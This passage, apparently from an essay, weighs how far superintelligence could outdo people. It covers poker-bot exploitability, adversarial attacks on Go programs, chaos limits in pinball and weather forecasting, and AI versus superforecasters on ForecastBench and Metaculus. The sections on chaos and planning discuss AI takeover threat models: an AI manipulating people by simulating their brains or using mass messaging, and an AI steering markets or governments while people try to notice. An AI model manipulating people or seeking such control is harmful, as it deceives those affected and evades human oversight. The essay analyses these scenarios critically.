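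People who played Cepheus on its website did worse than these programs. Bowling and colleagues took the 821 players with at least 500 hands, ranked them by half of their hands and measured their losses on the other half, so that lucky players would not look skilled. The best fifth lost 87 mbb per hand and the worst fifth 225. Top professionals would presumably lose less than these visitors. Cepheus does not try to find an opponent's weaknesses. It wins because many mistakes in poker, unlike those in rock-paper-scissors, cost money even against a player who ignores them. The visitors' exploitability must be at least as high as their losses to Cepheus, and if they are anything like the older programs, it is several times higher.

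### Bots that would do better to fold every hand

In no-limit hold'em, players can bet any amount they have, which raises the number of decision points from about 10¹⁴ in limit hold'em to more than 10¹⁶⁰. The leading programs of 2016 simplified the game by treating similar hands as identical and considering only a few bet sizes. They solved this smaller game and applied the solution to the real one.

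Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, tested no-limit poker programs with a simple method called local best response. It starts by treating every pair of cards the opponent could hold as equally likely. After each of the opponent's actions, it checks how often the opponent's program would take that action with each pair, and updates the probabilities. It then chooses its own action as if nobody would bet again after the opponent's reply.

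Suppose the pot is 10 chips and the method has a 40% chance of holding the better hand at the end. Checking, which means not betting, is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4 chips. Now suppose that the opponent would fold 60% of the time to a bet of 10, and that the method would win 30% of the time if the opponent called. The bet is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (0.3 × 20 − 0.7 × 10) = 5.6 chips,

so the method bets, even though it probably has the worse hand.

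This crude strategy won more than 3,180 mbb per hand from each of the four competition programs Lisý and Bowling tested, including the second- and third-placed programs of 2016. The programs would have lost less than a quarter as much by folding every hand. Yet the top three programs that year beat one another by less than 24 mbb per hand. Slumbot beat Act1 in the competition but was more exploitable.

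Most of the losses came from treating different hands as identical. Another program in the test distinguished every hand but considered only a few bet sizes. The method lost to this program when restricted to those sizes, but won about 2,400 mbb per hand when allowed to use others.

### Libratus beats professionals without studying them

In January 2017 the program Libratus played 120,000 hands of no-limit hold'em over 20 days against four of the best specialists in the two-player game. It won by 147 thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand, according to *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2017). That is about three times the 50 mbb per hand that Bowling and colleagues say professionals usually aim to win against a weaker player. A margin that large over so many hands is very unlikely to be luck.

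Brown and Sandholm (2017), who built Libratus, explain how it avoided the faults of earlier programs. Like those programs, it started with a solution to a simplified game, but it followed that solution only in the early betting rounds. From the third round at the latest, it worked out a more detailed strategy during the hand, without treating different cards as identical. If the opponent made a bet outside its plan, Libratus added that bet and solved the rest of the hand again. It chose the new strategy so that the opponent should gain little or nothing from the change, whatever cards they held.

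Libratus used the professionals' bets only to decide which gaps in its original strategy were worth filling. The strategies it computed for those gaps were also meant to be hard for anyone to exploit, and did not target the four professionals' habits. The professionals were therefore exploitable for at least the 147 mbb per hand they lost, and an opponent that had also learned their habits could probably have won more. Libratus's own exploitability is harder to judge, because the full game is far too large for anyone to compute a best response.

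### Why the target has to stand still

If programs that practised for tens of millions of games still have large weaknesses, undiscovered weaknesses in people would not be surprising. A long period in which nobody finds a weakness is little evidence that none exists. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited either of its weaknesses before they did.

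However, the researchers had advantages that an adversary would lack against a person. The attacker that discovered the rings played about a million training games. Playing that many one-hour games against a person would take about 115 years without a break, and the person would remember the earlier games. Local best response requires even more access, because it uses what the opponent would do with each of more than a thousand possible hands, and nobody can get that information from a human player during a game.

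People also correct some mistakes much faster than KataGo did. Tseng and colleagues note that anyone can easily tell a novice how to defend against the ring attack, and that the novice will then recognise rings of other shapes. KataGo was trained on such positions for over a year and still lost to a new variation. Even a small change in the target can spoil an attack. The attacker that tricked KataGo into passing became less effective against an older version as it specialised in beating the newest one, and its win rate against the older version fell to about 22%.

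An attacker might get round these limits by practising on one victim and then using the same attack on another. Without any further training, the ring attacker won 6% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other programs that the best humans almost never beat. Pelrine, who could adapt the attack during a game, also beat Leela Zero. People differ more from one another than these programs do, but they share many habits, which is how the Leela odds bots can set traps for players they have never faced. An adversary who found a weakness that most people share would not need a million attempts on any one person, and someone who had learned to resist the attack could protect others only by warning them.

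## Pinball and weather: where chaos limits every predictor

A Go program has the exact position of every stone, so it can keep gaining from better calculation. But nobody can measure the starting state of a physical system perfectly. In a chaotic system, small errors in that measurement grow exponentially, so detailed prediction fails after a finite time, however clever the predictor is. Some sceptics conclude that a superintelligence would have a much smaller advantage over people in the real world than engines have in chess.

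### The prediction horizon

Suppose a forecaster starts with an error ε, and the error doubles every d days. After t days the error is ε × 2^(t/d). If the forecast stops being useful when the error reaches Δ, the forecaster can see ahead for

T = d × log₂(Δ/ε)

days. This is the prediction horizon. If errors double daily and the starting error is a thousandth of what the forecaster can tolerate, the horizon is about 10 days. Instruments a thousand times more accurate would extend it to 20 days, and another thousandfold improvement would extend it to 30. A millionfold improvement therefore only triples the horizon.

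A cleverer forecaster can reduce ε by building better instruments or inferring more from existing ones, and can also use more accurate equations. The doubling time d is a property of the system, so a forecaster can change it only by changing the system.

### Pinball, bounce by bounce

Jeffrey Heninger's calculation for AI Impacts reduces pinball to a ball moving at constant speed between three round disks, without friction or slope. The error grows as follows:

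1. The ball approaches a disk of radius R along a line that passes the disk's centre at a distance b. It strikes the disk at an angle θ from head-on, where b = R sin θ.
2. A second ball on a parallel path, a tiny distance db to one side, strikes at a slightly different angle. The difference is dθ = db/(R cos θ).
3. Each ball bounces off at the angle at which it arrived, which doubles the difference. The two paths now diverge at an angle of 2dθ.
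4. The balls travel at least a distance L to the next disk, and by then they are at least 2L dθ apart. Since cos θ is never more than 1, the gap has grown by a factor of at least 2L/R.

With R = 2 cm and L = 5 cm, the error grows at least fivefold per bounce. Over 12 bounces, an atom-sized error of 10⁻¹⁰ metres grows by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, to 2.4 cm. One ball could then hit the centre of a disk while the other missed it completely, which is why the limit given earlier was 12 bounces.

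| Error in the ball's starting position | Bounces until the error reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 0.1 millimetres | 3.3 |
| 1 micrometre | 6.2 |
| The width of an atom | 11.9 |
| A thousandth of an atom's width | 16.2 |

Measuring a thousand times more precisely adds only about four bounces to a prediction. But someone who can place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre can plan only about three bounces ahead, so a machine with nearly atomic precision could still do far better than a person.

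Heninger argues that quantum uncertainty makes it impossible to start with an error smaller than an atom, but this limit is too strict for a real pinball, which weighs about 80 grams. The uncertainty principle alone would allow an error roughly ten million times smaller. In practice, the vibrating atoms in the ball and the disks would probably prevent such precision, and even if they didn't, we could predict only ten more bounces.

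*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) applies this reasoning to a mind with unlimited intelligence and computing power that must still obey the laws of physics. In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force and position in nature and could calculate the whole future. Heninger and Johnson reply that in a chaotic system, knowing the present approximately is not enough to know the future even approximately. This conclusion is secure for any system shown to be chaotic, but it applies to the details. Nobody can predict which disk a ball will hit on its 20th bounce, yet it may be easy to predict what share of balls will escape at each bounce. In more complicated systems, even these statistics can change unpredictably.

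### How far ahead anyone could forecast the weather

The formula allows any horizon if the starting error is small enough, so it sets no absolute limit. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz gave a reason to think that weather forecasts do have one. In his model, errors in small features, such as individual gusts, double faster than errors in large features and then spread to the larger ones. Suppose that confining the errors to features half as large extends the forecast by one day, the next halving by 0.6 days, the next by 0.36 days, and so on. Even infinitely many halvings would then add only 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 days in total.

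Whether this happens in the real atmosphere depends on how much of the wind's energy is in small-scale motion. Zhang, Sun and colleagues tested it in *What is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (2019), using the European forecasting centre's most detailed global model. They ran sets of ten forecasts from slightly different starting conditions, first with differences as large as the real uncertainty and then with differences a tenth as large. Forecasts of large-scale weather were useful for about ten days at the time, and the smaller differences extended this by up to five days.

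One of their examples is a cold spell in northern Europe in January 2016, which a 15-day forecast failed to predict. A second forecast, started from almost identical conditions, instead predicted extreme cold across most of the United States, where temperatures turned out to be normal or slightly warm.

The five-day gain is close to what the simple formula gives. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*, a 2026 paper on AI weather models, found that the models' errors double about every 33 to 37 hours. A starting error one tenth as large needs log₂10, or about 3.3, more doublings to reach the same size, which takes 4.6 to 5.1 days. A second tenfold reduction would add another five days if the doubling time stayed constant, but much less if Lorenz was right. Zhang and colleagues agree with Lorenz and treat a tenth of today's starting error as nearly perfect.

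Other researchers have questioned their methods, and Zhang's group defended the estimate in *Reply to “Comments on ‘What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?’”* (2020). Vonich and Hakim (2025) report in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* that similar experiments with other detailed models put the limit at about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. They trace the familiar two-week figure to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and others, which relied on a primitive model in which errors doubled every five days. They also note that Lorenz's 1969 model left out important processes and was poorly suited to estimating the limit, as he later acknowledged.

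So a limit probably exists, but its position is uncertain by a week or more, and it is easy to confuse with what current forecasts can do. Heninger and Johnson write that weather simulations become useless after about ten days, but that is roughly how far ahead the best forecasts reached when Zhang's group measured them, up from seven days thirty years earlier.

### Hurricane forecasts passed a suspected ceiling

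Forecasts of where hurricanes will go improved greatly after 1990. Zhang and colleagues report that five-day forecasts for the Atlantic in 2016 had a smaller average error than two-day forecasts in 1990. But in *Have We Reached the Limits of Predictability for Tropical Cyclone Track Forecasting?* (2018), Landsea and Cangialosi of the US National Hurricane Center wrote that recent seasons suggested improvements had slowed or perhaps stopped.

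Eight years later, an AI model has moved well past that point. Google DeepMind (2026) reported in *Nature* in August that its model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones, a gain it compares to about a decade of ordinary progress. The model also predicts a storm's strength, which had been harder to forecast than its path. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Hurricane Center, found that DeepMind's model beat all other computer guidance on both path and strength over the whole 2025 Atlantic season (Freedman, 2025, *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model*).

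Results for single storms are less informative but easier to picture. Before Hurricane Isaias came ashore near Destin, Florida, in October 2026, conventional models initially predicted that it would head towards southeastern Louisiana. DeepMind's model predicted the western Florida Panhandle from the start, according to KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026). Human specialists still choose among the models and blend them, partly because individual models can "wildly flip" their predictions from one run to the next, as Dan Brown of the Hurricane Center says in The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026).

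The atmosphere was as chaotic in 2018 as it is now. People using physics-based models and supercomputers had not reached the limit that chaos sets, though a few seasons with little improvement made it look as if they might have. The 66 years in which professional Go hardly improved were misleading in the same way. A three-day forecast is well inside any estimate of the limit, so there was never a strong reason to think chaos had stopped progress at that range.

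Experts have misjudged what is possible in weather forecasting before. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that forecasting from past data alone would require around 10³⁰ years of weather records, but today's AI models learn from about 40 years. The estimate assumed a forecaster who searches the records for a day that closely matches today, whereas neural networks learn general patterns in how the weather changes.

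### Thirty-day forecasts in hindsight

Research using AI models has also reopened the question of the two-week limit. Vonich and Hakim took GraphCast, a Google DeepMind weather model, and looked for the starting conditions that would have produced the best forecasts for 2020. They ran a forecast, compared it with the actual weather, and adjusted the starting conditions to reduce the error. They repeated this over longer and longer periods, up to 32 days.

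The adjustments reduced the error of ten-day forecasts by an average of 86% and never failed in 732 attempts. In a smaller set of 61 forecasts, the model stayed useful by the usual standard for 27.5 days. Vonich and Hakim conclude that the large-scale weather is probably predictable for at least a month, and that small-scale errors may affect it only weakly.

But nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because choosing the starting conditions required knowing the weather that followed. Chaos makes such a fit easier, since small changes at the start can greatly change the model's later weather. Some of the adjustment also compensated for GraphCast's faults. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted conditions to Pangu-Weather, a model from Huawei, the error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. Errors in GraphCast double about once a day, so extending a real ten-day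 forecast to 30 days would require starting errors about a million (2²⁰) times smaller.

Vonich and Hakim have some evidence that they found more than a trick. The adjustments were about as large as typical errors in weather records, and on average they strengthened the tropical circulation, which other research suggests the records understate. It is still disputed whether a model like GraphCast can reveal the limit at all. GraphCast doesn't reproduce the rapid early growth of tiny errors that is supposed to cause the limit, and neither do four newer AI models tested in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026).

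Hassanzadeh and colleagues explain that AI weather models are chaotic but never learn how quickly errors grow in the smallest and fastest motions, because their training data leaves those motions out. This omission seems to help the models. The team studied a simple mathematical system with 8 slow variables that represent large-scale weather and 256 fast ones. A network trained on frequent data about all the variables reproduced the explosive error growth, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse than those of a network trained only on the slow variables, at longer intervals.

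Pangu-Weather showed a similar pattern. The version that forecasts in 24-hour steps was useful for 9.3 days, while the version that uses one-hour steps was useful for only 2.0 days. The one-hour version has to run 24 times to forecast one day, so its own errors have more chances to accumulate, which may explain part of the difference. In the simple system, however, networks given only the slow variables generally kept their slow error growth even with the shortest steps.

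A good forecaster can therefore gain by ignoring details that nobody can track and learning their average effect. The real atmosphere still limits prediction, because small-scale motions disturb the weather whether or not a model includes them. But the doubling time of errors in a very detailed simulation can make large-scale weather seem harder to forecast than it is.

### Chaos in the brain

Heninger and Johnson also offer more ambitious conjectures about people. They think chaos probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable, which would make people harder to manipulate. They also find it plausible that some human abilities depend on amplifying atomic-scale uncertainty. The evidence for both is much weaker than the evidence for pinball.

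AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) reviews the experiments. Single nerve cells can behave chaotically, and in one small network from guinea pigs, uncertainty doubled every 5 to 10 milliseconds. When a light flashes fewer than 9 times a second, the retina responds the same way to each flash. Above 9 flashes a second the pattern repeats every two flashes, above 12 every four, and above 15 the response becomes chaotic.

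It is less clear whether the whole brain is chaotic. Electrical recordings from the scalp are plainly chaotic during epileptic seizures, when uncertainty doubles every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. In normal activity, researchers disagree about whether the irregular signals are chaos or noise. Wang's *A week in the life of the human brain* describes recordings from inside the skulls of 20 people over 3 to 12 days. Their brain networks formed stable states that predicted what they were doing, and changes in behaviour came with bursts of chaotic activity. People may therefore be fairly predictable for long stretches but much less so when they switch activities.

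AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) applies this to manipulation. One way to manipulate somebody would be to simulate their brain, try thousands of messages on the simulation and send the one that works best. Chaos could make this fail. If uncertainty in ordinary thought doubled as quickly as in a seizure, even a billionfold improvement in measuring the brain would extend the forecast by only 9 to 15 seconds.

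But manipulators rarely need a forecast like that. A fraudster who knows that one person in a thousand answers a certain message can send it to a million people and expect about a thousand replies, give or take about 32, without knowing who will answer. The Leela odds bots similarly set traps based on mistakes people tend to make. In a conversation, a manipulator can also watch how the other person reacts and adjust. AI Impacts suggested checking how well people can brainwash one another, but had not done so. Tests of persuasion on real people are better evidence about manipulation than recordings of nerve cells.

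### Does chaos blunt long-term planning?

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman extended the argument to companies and governments. They accept that AI will surpass people in many technical fields, but argue that extra intelligence helps less as plans reach further ahead, because far enough into the future a complicated model predicts no better than a simple rule of thumb. They imagine a company run entirely by AI competing with one that has a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and they expect the AI chief executive to have little or no advantage.

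Barak and Edelman's evidence includes the scores of Swedish men on army entrance tests. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, chief executives of large companies 0.85, members of parliament 0.7 and mayors 0.6. They reason that if processing information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the very top of the range.

The data are only weak evidence for this, because they show who gets these jobs but give little indication of how much better a more intelligent person would do them. AI Impacts points out that the pattern would also appear if leaders needed other qualities, such as charisma, that don't always go with high scores. The division between long-term and short-term work is also doubtful. A reader of the essay notes that science depends on long programmes, such as Richard Hamilton's outline for proving the Poincaré conjecture in three dimensions,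 which was not certain to work until Grigori Perelman completed it.

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, objects to the use of chaos theory itself. Chaos erases information about the starting point in systems that keep moving through the same limited range of states, as the weather does. Wealth and technology can instead keep growing for a very long time before reaching any physical limit, so a planner who builds them up faster can gain a lasting advantage.

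Suppose two firms start out the same size, and the better-run one grows two percentage points faster in an average year. Luck typically moves the difference by 14 points in either direction, independently each year. The better-run firm has about a 56% chance of being ahead after one year and about an 84% chance after 50 years. Nobody could have predicted the result of any particular year, but skill matters more over the long run because the average advantage grows in proportion to time, while the typical effect of luck grows only with the square root of time.

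Barak replied that one can separate a predictable trend from the chaotic part. He argued that simple rules capture the trend best and that complex rules are more sensitive to noise. This is a fair point about forecasting, since anyone can see that the better-run firm is likely to win, but it doesn't show that running a firm better is simple. Kosoy also noted that slow and fast processes happen at the same time, so a planner can start with goals for the slow ones and work back to what has to happen soon.

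Barak and Edelman have a better case against elaborate schemes in which each step depends on the one before. AI Impacts describes a story like this, in which an AI's remark slightly changes a listener's tone of voice, and a long chain of consequences ends with factories that can kill everyone. No amount of intelligence could plan that chain, because too many of the events in it would be unpredictable. Still, AI Impacts doubts that people with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence, since people are bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable.

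### Steering and avoiding chaos

Chaos does not make planning useless. People have carried out many plans, including reaching the Moon, despite the same storms and crowds that are supposed to stop a superintelligence. Anyone who argues that chaos would stop one therefore has to show that people have already found most of the order in the world. Nobody has shown this, and recent progress in weather forecasting counts against it.

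One way to control a chaotic system is to keep correcting it. Suppose a device could measure the pinball's path after every bounce and nudge the ball back to within a tenth of a millimetre of the intended path. By the next bounce the error would have grown to about half a millimetre, and the device would correct it again. It could keep the ball between the disks for hundreds of bounces, although nobody could predict more than about 12 without correction. Sensitivity to small changes helps, because a tiny nudge has a large effect later. Some systems can be controlled without measurement. For example, shaking the pivot of a double pendulum up and down fast enough can hold it upright, though it would normally swing chaotically.

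Good pinball players mostly avoid the chaos. As Heninger explains, they catch the ball with the flippers and aim for a ramp that scores points and returns the ball to them. Other plans don't depend on a forecast. A city that builds a sea wall doesn't need to know when the next big storm will come, and a farmer with irrigation can cope with a drought that nobody predicted. A superintelligence would presumably also prefer such plans.

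AI Impacts accepts much of this. It grants that many important systems are hard to prove chaotic, that engineers can sometimes remove the chaos, and that some chaotic systems can be controlled. So not every chaotic system is beyond prediction and control.

Steering a chaotic system also has limits. The controller has to act on the right part of the system before the errors grow too large, which may be impossible inside a brain if the important disturbances start with single atoms. It then has to keep making corrections, because the system soon drifts off course without them. An AI that tried to steer a market or a government would need continued access to it, and every intervention would give people another chance to notice and respond.

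## Forecasting world events: people and machines compared

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, because people are already close to the limit of how accurate such forecasts can be. This is plausible because small accidents can decide a close vote or start a war. The standard for comparison is *superforecasters*, people with a record of unusually accurate probability forecasts of world events. The best AI systems roughly matched them in 2026, but no test up to December 2026 shows AI clearly ahead.

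### The Brier score and irreducible error

The *Brier score* of a forecast is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives a candidate a 70% chance of winning. If the candidate wins, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09, and if the candidate loses, it is (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. Someone who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25.

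Now suppose that 70% is the best possible forecast, given everything that anyone could find out before the vote. A forecaster who says 70% can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. One who says 90% can expect 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. In general, if the best possible probability is q and the forecaster says p, the expected score is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The first term is the irreducible error. The second is the forecaster's own error, which for the best human forecasters is the headroom. An election happens only once, so nobody can observe q, and we can measure only the sum of the two terms from a forecaster's results. A forecaster may therefore score well because the questions were easy, or score poorly on questions that nobody could have answered better.

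### How ForecastBench compares forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuing test with 500 questions in each round. Half are "dataset questions", which software generates from sources such as economic statistics and records of armed conflict. The other half are "market questions", which come from forecasting sites such as Metaculus and from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. For market questions, forecasters see the market price or crowd forecast as it stood ten days before their answers are due.

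Superforecasters answered one round of questions, in July 2024, and the latest AI systems have answered different ones. A plain average of Brier scores, where lower is better, would favour whoever got the easier questions. For market questions, ForecastBench adjusts for this by subtracting the market price's Brier score on the same question, as Dominus (2026) explains in *The Copier Line*. The median forecast of 39 superforecasters scored 0.0830 on 57 market questions for which prices scored 0.1003, so their adjusted score is −0.0173. An AI system that scored 0.060 on questions for which prices scored 0.065 would have a better raw score than the superforecasters but a worse adjusted score, −0.005. Dataset questions have no market price, so ForecastBench estimates their difficulty from forecasters' results.

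The leaderboard converts the adjusted score A into an index, on which Epoch AI describes 100% as perfect and 50% as an uninformed guess:

index = 100 × (1 − √(A + C)).

Here C is the average Brier score of market prices across all market questions. In August 2026 it was 0.0769, which gave the superforecasters an index of 75.6. In April, when C was lower, their index was 80.3. None of their forecasts had changed between the two dates, so only indexes from the same date are comparable.

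### From a clear human lead to a statistical tie

In mid-2025, the best human forecasters were still well ahead of language models. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, Lu (2025) tested language models on 464 questions from Metaculus. The best models had better Brier scores than the site's crowd but were significantly less accurate than a group of experts.

In November 2025, the hedge fund Bridgewater reported that its forecasting system had matched superforecasters on ForecastBench (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025, *AIA Forecaster*). The system forecast events that had already happened, using only news from before the forecast date. Later news can easily leak into such tests, although the team built a filter to catch it. On a harder set of 1,610 questions from active prediction markets, the system did slightly worse than the market price.

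Machines did less well on live forecasts. In January 2026, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds estimated in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that superforecasters led on ForecastBench by 0.017 Brier points, equivalent to about a year of AI progress. They projected that machines would catch up in November 2026, with a 95% range from January 2026 to November 2027.

Parity probably came sooner. In the Forecasting Research Institute's July 2026 report, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the leading AI system, from the company Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, with a one-sided p-value of 0.41. If the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed, in the same direction, about 41% of the time. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were also statistically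 indistinguishable, with p-values of 0.14 to 0.16. Cassi's was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions, which more often call for judgement about one-off events.

Metaculus has compared people and machines on the same new questions since 2024. It sets a team of its professional forecasters, chosen for their records on the site, against a team of the ten best bots from a separate set of questions. When an event happens, the bots' score is 100 × ln(b/h), where b is the probability the bots gave it and h the probability the humans gave it. A score of −20 means that the bots gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did. The latest results are in Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*:

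| Tournament | Bots' average score against professionals | Professionals significantly ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The professionals have still never lost, but the summer result was nearly a tie. Its p-value of 0.935 implies a margin of error of about plus or minus 6 points, so either team could be several points better than the other. Four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

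In September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to anyone, for the first time. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, other AIs came second and fifth. One man in Texas built the winning bot and says he spent less than 150 hours on it. The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, and luck matters a lot over one season. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, compares such wins to exhibition matches. But a year earlier the same writer thought language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions.

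### Is the parity real?

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the institute's result. Its *Not So Fast* argues that ForecastBench compares AI systems that keep improving with people who forecast once, in 2024. Those people rarely updated their forecasts and worked largely alone, although superforecasters did better in teams in earlier experiments.

In its July report, the institute conceded that its comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that grows less reliable with time. It said the results were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead, and it promised a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

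People who used the news of July 2024 to predict later events were not at a disadvantage, so the age of their forecasts matters less than it seems. It would matter if people have become better forecasters since then, or if the adjustment for difficulty is wrong. Dominus checked whether the superforecasters had an unusual mix of uncertain and nearly settled market questions. Correcting for this changed the superforecasters' score by only 0.0006, but their sample of 57 resolved market questions is small.

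The comparison also favours the humans because it sets a single model against the median of a crowd, as a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's October 2025 update, *How well can large language models predict the future*, pointed out. Such a median is usually more accurate than any one member's forecast. The Metaculus tournaments avoid both problems by matching a team against a team on current questions. In July, Good Judgment could still cite the professionals' large leads in those tournaments, but the 2026 results show almost no lead.

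Good Judgment raises a harder objection by asking whether the leading systems do much more than process market prices. The institute had found that the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Cassi's system does use market prices. According to Bastani and colleagues, it searches for news, combines the forecasts of several language models, and reconsiders its answer if the answer differs much from the market price. That last step improved its Brier score by nearly 0.01.

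Dominus tested how many forecasters improve on the market price. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price they had seen, and none did demonstrably better after correcting for the number of tests. The institute's own baseline models typically scored 51.5 on the index without the price and 68.1 with it, but would have scored 70.9 by submitting the price unchanged.

Two entries, Cassi's system (uncorrected p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (uncorrected p = 0.017), came close to beating the price. With so many entries, about two would probably look this good by chance. But other people had singled out these two before Dominus ran the tests, so luck is a less likely explanation. The superforecasters also saw the prices and sometimes relied on them, so copying the prices is a poor reason to dismiss only the machine's score.

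The institute told Dominus that systems in its tournament can use tools to look things up, so they should be compared with the market price on the day forecasts are due. It had already reported that the most accurate models had access to the crowd's forecasts. It also publishes a leaderboard for models without access to market prices, but plans to retire that leaderboard.

Good Judgment cites a Financial Times test as evidence that superforecasters still have better judgement. In forecasting the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions, an AI system did about as well as the market, while superforecasters did better. In September 2025 the superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, when the market was in the low 90s. The Fed did cut rates, but that proves little, because a market forecast of 92% would have scored 0.0064, against 0 for the superforecasters. If the superforecasters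 had been wrong, they would have scored 1, the worst possible score.

Good Judgment's complaint about the choice of questions is stronger. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was about geopolitics, but these tests mix geopolitics with sport, weather and finance. The institute's examples of market questions include whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest on record.

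### A shared ceiling or a brief crossing?

If people and machines have both reached the limit of what anyone can know in advance, their scores should stay close. But if machines are still improving, they will match human scores only briefly before passing them, as chess engines did around 1997.

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* estimates that ordinary language models improve on Metaculus by about 0.9 points a month, which would be 3.6 points over a four-month season. Between spring and summer 2026 the bot team gained about 1 point on the professionals. Wilson's p-value of 0.784 for that change implies an uncertainty of about 7 points either way, so the data fit both steady progress and a complete stop.

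Even a tie lasting several years would be ambiguous, because people can use the machines. Top forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their analysis, according to Telling the Future. If professionals start from the best system's forecast, their scores will improve as the system does. The tie would then be like one between a chess engine and a person using a copy of it.

### How predictable are human affairs?

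The best-known evidence for a low ceiling is the Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and others described in 2020. In it, 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for children and their households when the children were fifteen, including school grades and eviction. The teams had nearly 13,000 variables on more than 4,000 families, covering the years from a child's birth to age nine.

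The organisers measured success with R², which is 0 for a forecaster who always predicts the average and 1 for a perfect one. The best models reached about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. They barely beat a simple model with four predictors, such as the mother's education and how the family was doing when the child was nine.

This is strong evidence that clever methods could extract little more from that dataset. It is weaker evidence of irreducible error, because the data may have lacked important facts, such as a landlord's plans or a parent's health. A few thousand families may also be too few for a complex model to learn which of thousands of variables matter. The task was to predict individual lives rather than elections, and no superforecasters took part.

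A 2010 study co-written by Daniel Reeves supports the same conclusion. It found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% for sports results and 6% for film revenues, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* The post argues that sports leagues deliberately keep teams evenly matched, so even a large gain in skill looks small. Adding teams' records to a model based only on which side was at home improved its accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, and the market was more accurate by another 0.4 points.

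Sports results are also a poor guide to geopolitics. Prediction markets for sports scored about 0.04 Brier points better than answering 50% every time, while Metaculus's professionals scored 0.13 better, on mostly geopolitical questions. These margins don't show how much the professionals could still improve, however. Answering 50% every time scores 0.25, so their average score must be about 0.12. If the best possible forecast on every question were 86% or 14%, the irreducible error would be 0.86 × 0.14 = 0.12, and they could not improve. If it were 95% or 5%, the irreducible error would be 0.05, and more than half of their score would be avoidable.

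Most people are far from any limit on forecasting skill. According to Hindustan Times, Barbara Mellers and others found in 2015 that superforecasters could predict which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead. The regular forecasters had volunteered for a forecasting tournament, so the general public is probably further behind. On Astral Codex Ten's rough scale, answering 50% to every question scores −20, the average person scores 0 and professional superforecasters score 35.

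Some evidence suggests that even the best forecasts could be improved. Alur and colleagues found that averaging their system's forecasts with market prices beat the prices alone, so the market had not used all the available information. AI systems also have faults that look fixable. They tend to hedge, and giving 60% to an event that should get 85% worsens the expected Brier score by (0.85 − 0.60)² ≈ 0.06. Bridgewater's system corrects for this by pushing forecasts away from 50%. *Telling the Future* adds that AI forecasters cannot read some web pages that people can.

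Money won on prediction markets is less informative. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the market Kalshi, according to Hindustan Times. That was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, so luck may have helped. The developer told Astral Codex Ten that he could not repeat it because the easy money was gone. He had shown that many prices were wrong, but a machine can profit from obvious errors just by checking hundreds of markets faster than people can.

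Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, says that the best human and machine forecasters have both underestimated progress in AI every year. In summer 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it did. Some AI specialists have done better. The underestimates all concern one trend, so they may amount to one big mistake rather than many. But they show that people and machines can agree closely without being near the limit of forecasting accuracy.

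### What would show headroom above the best people

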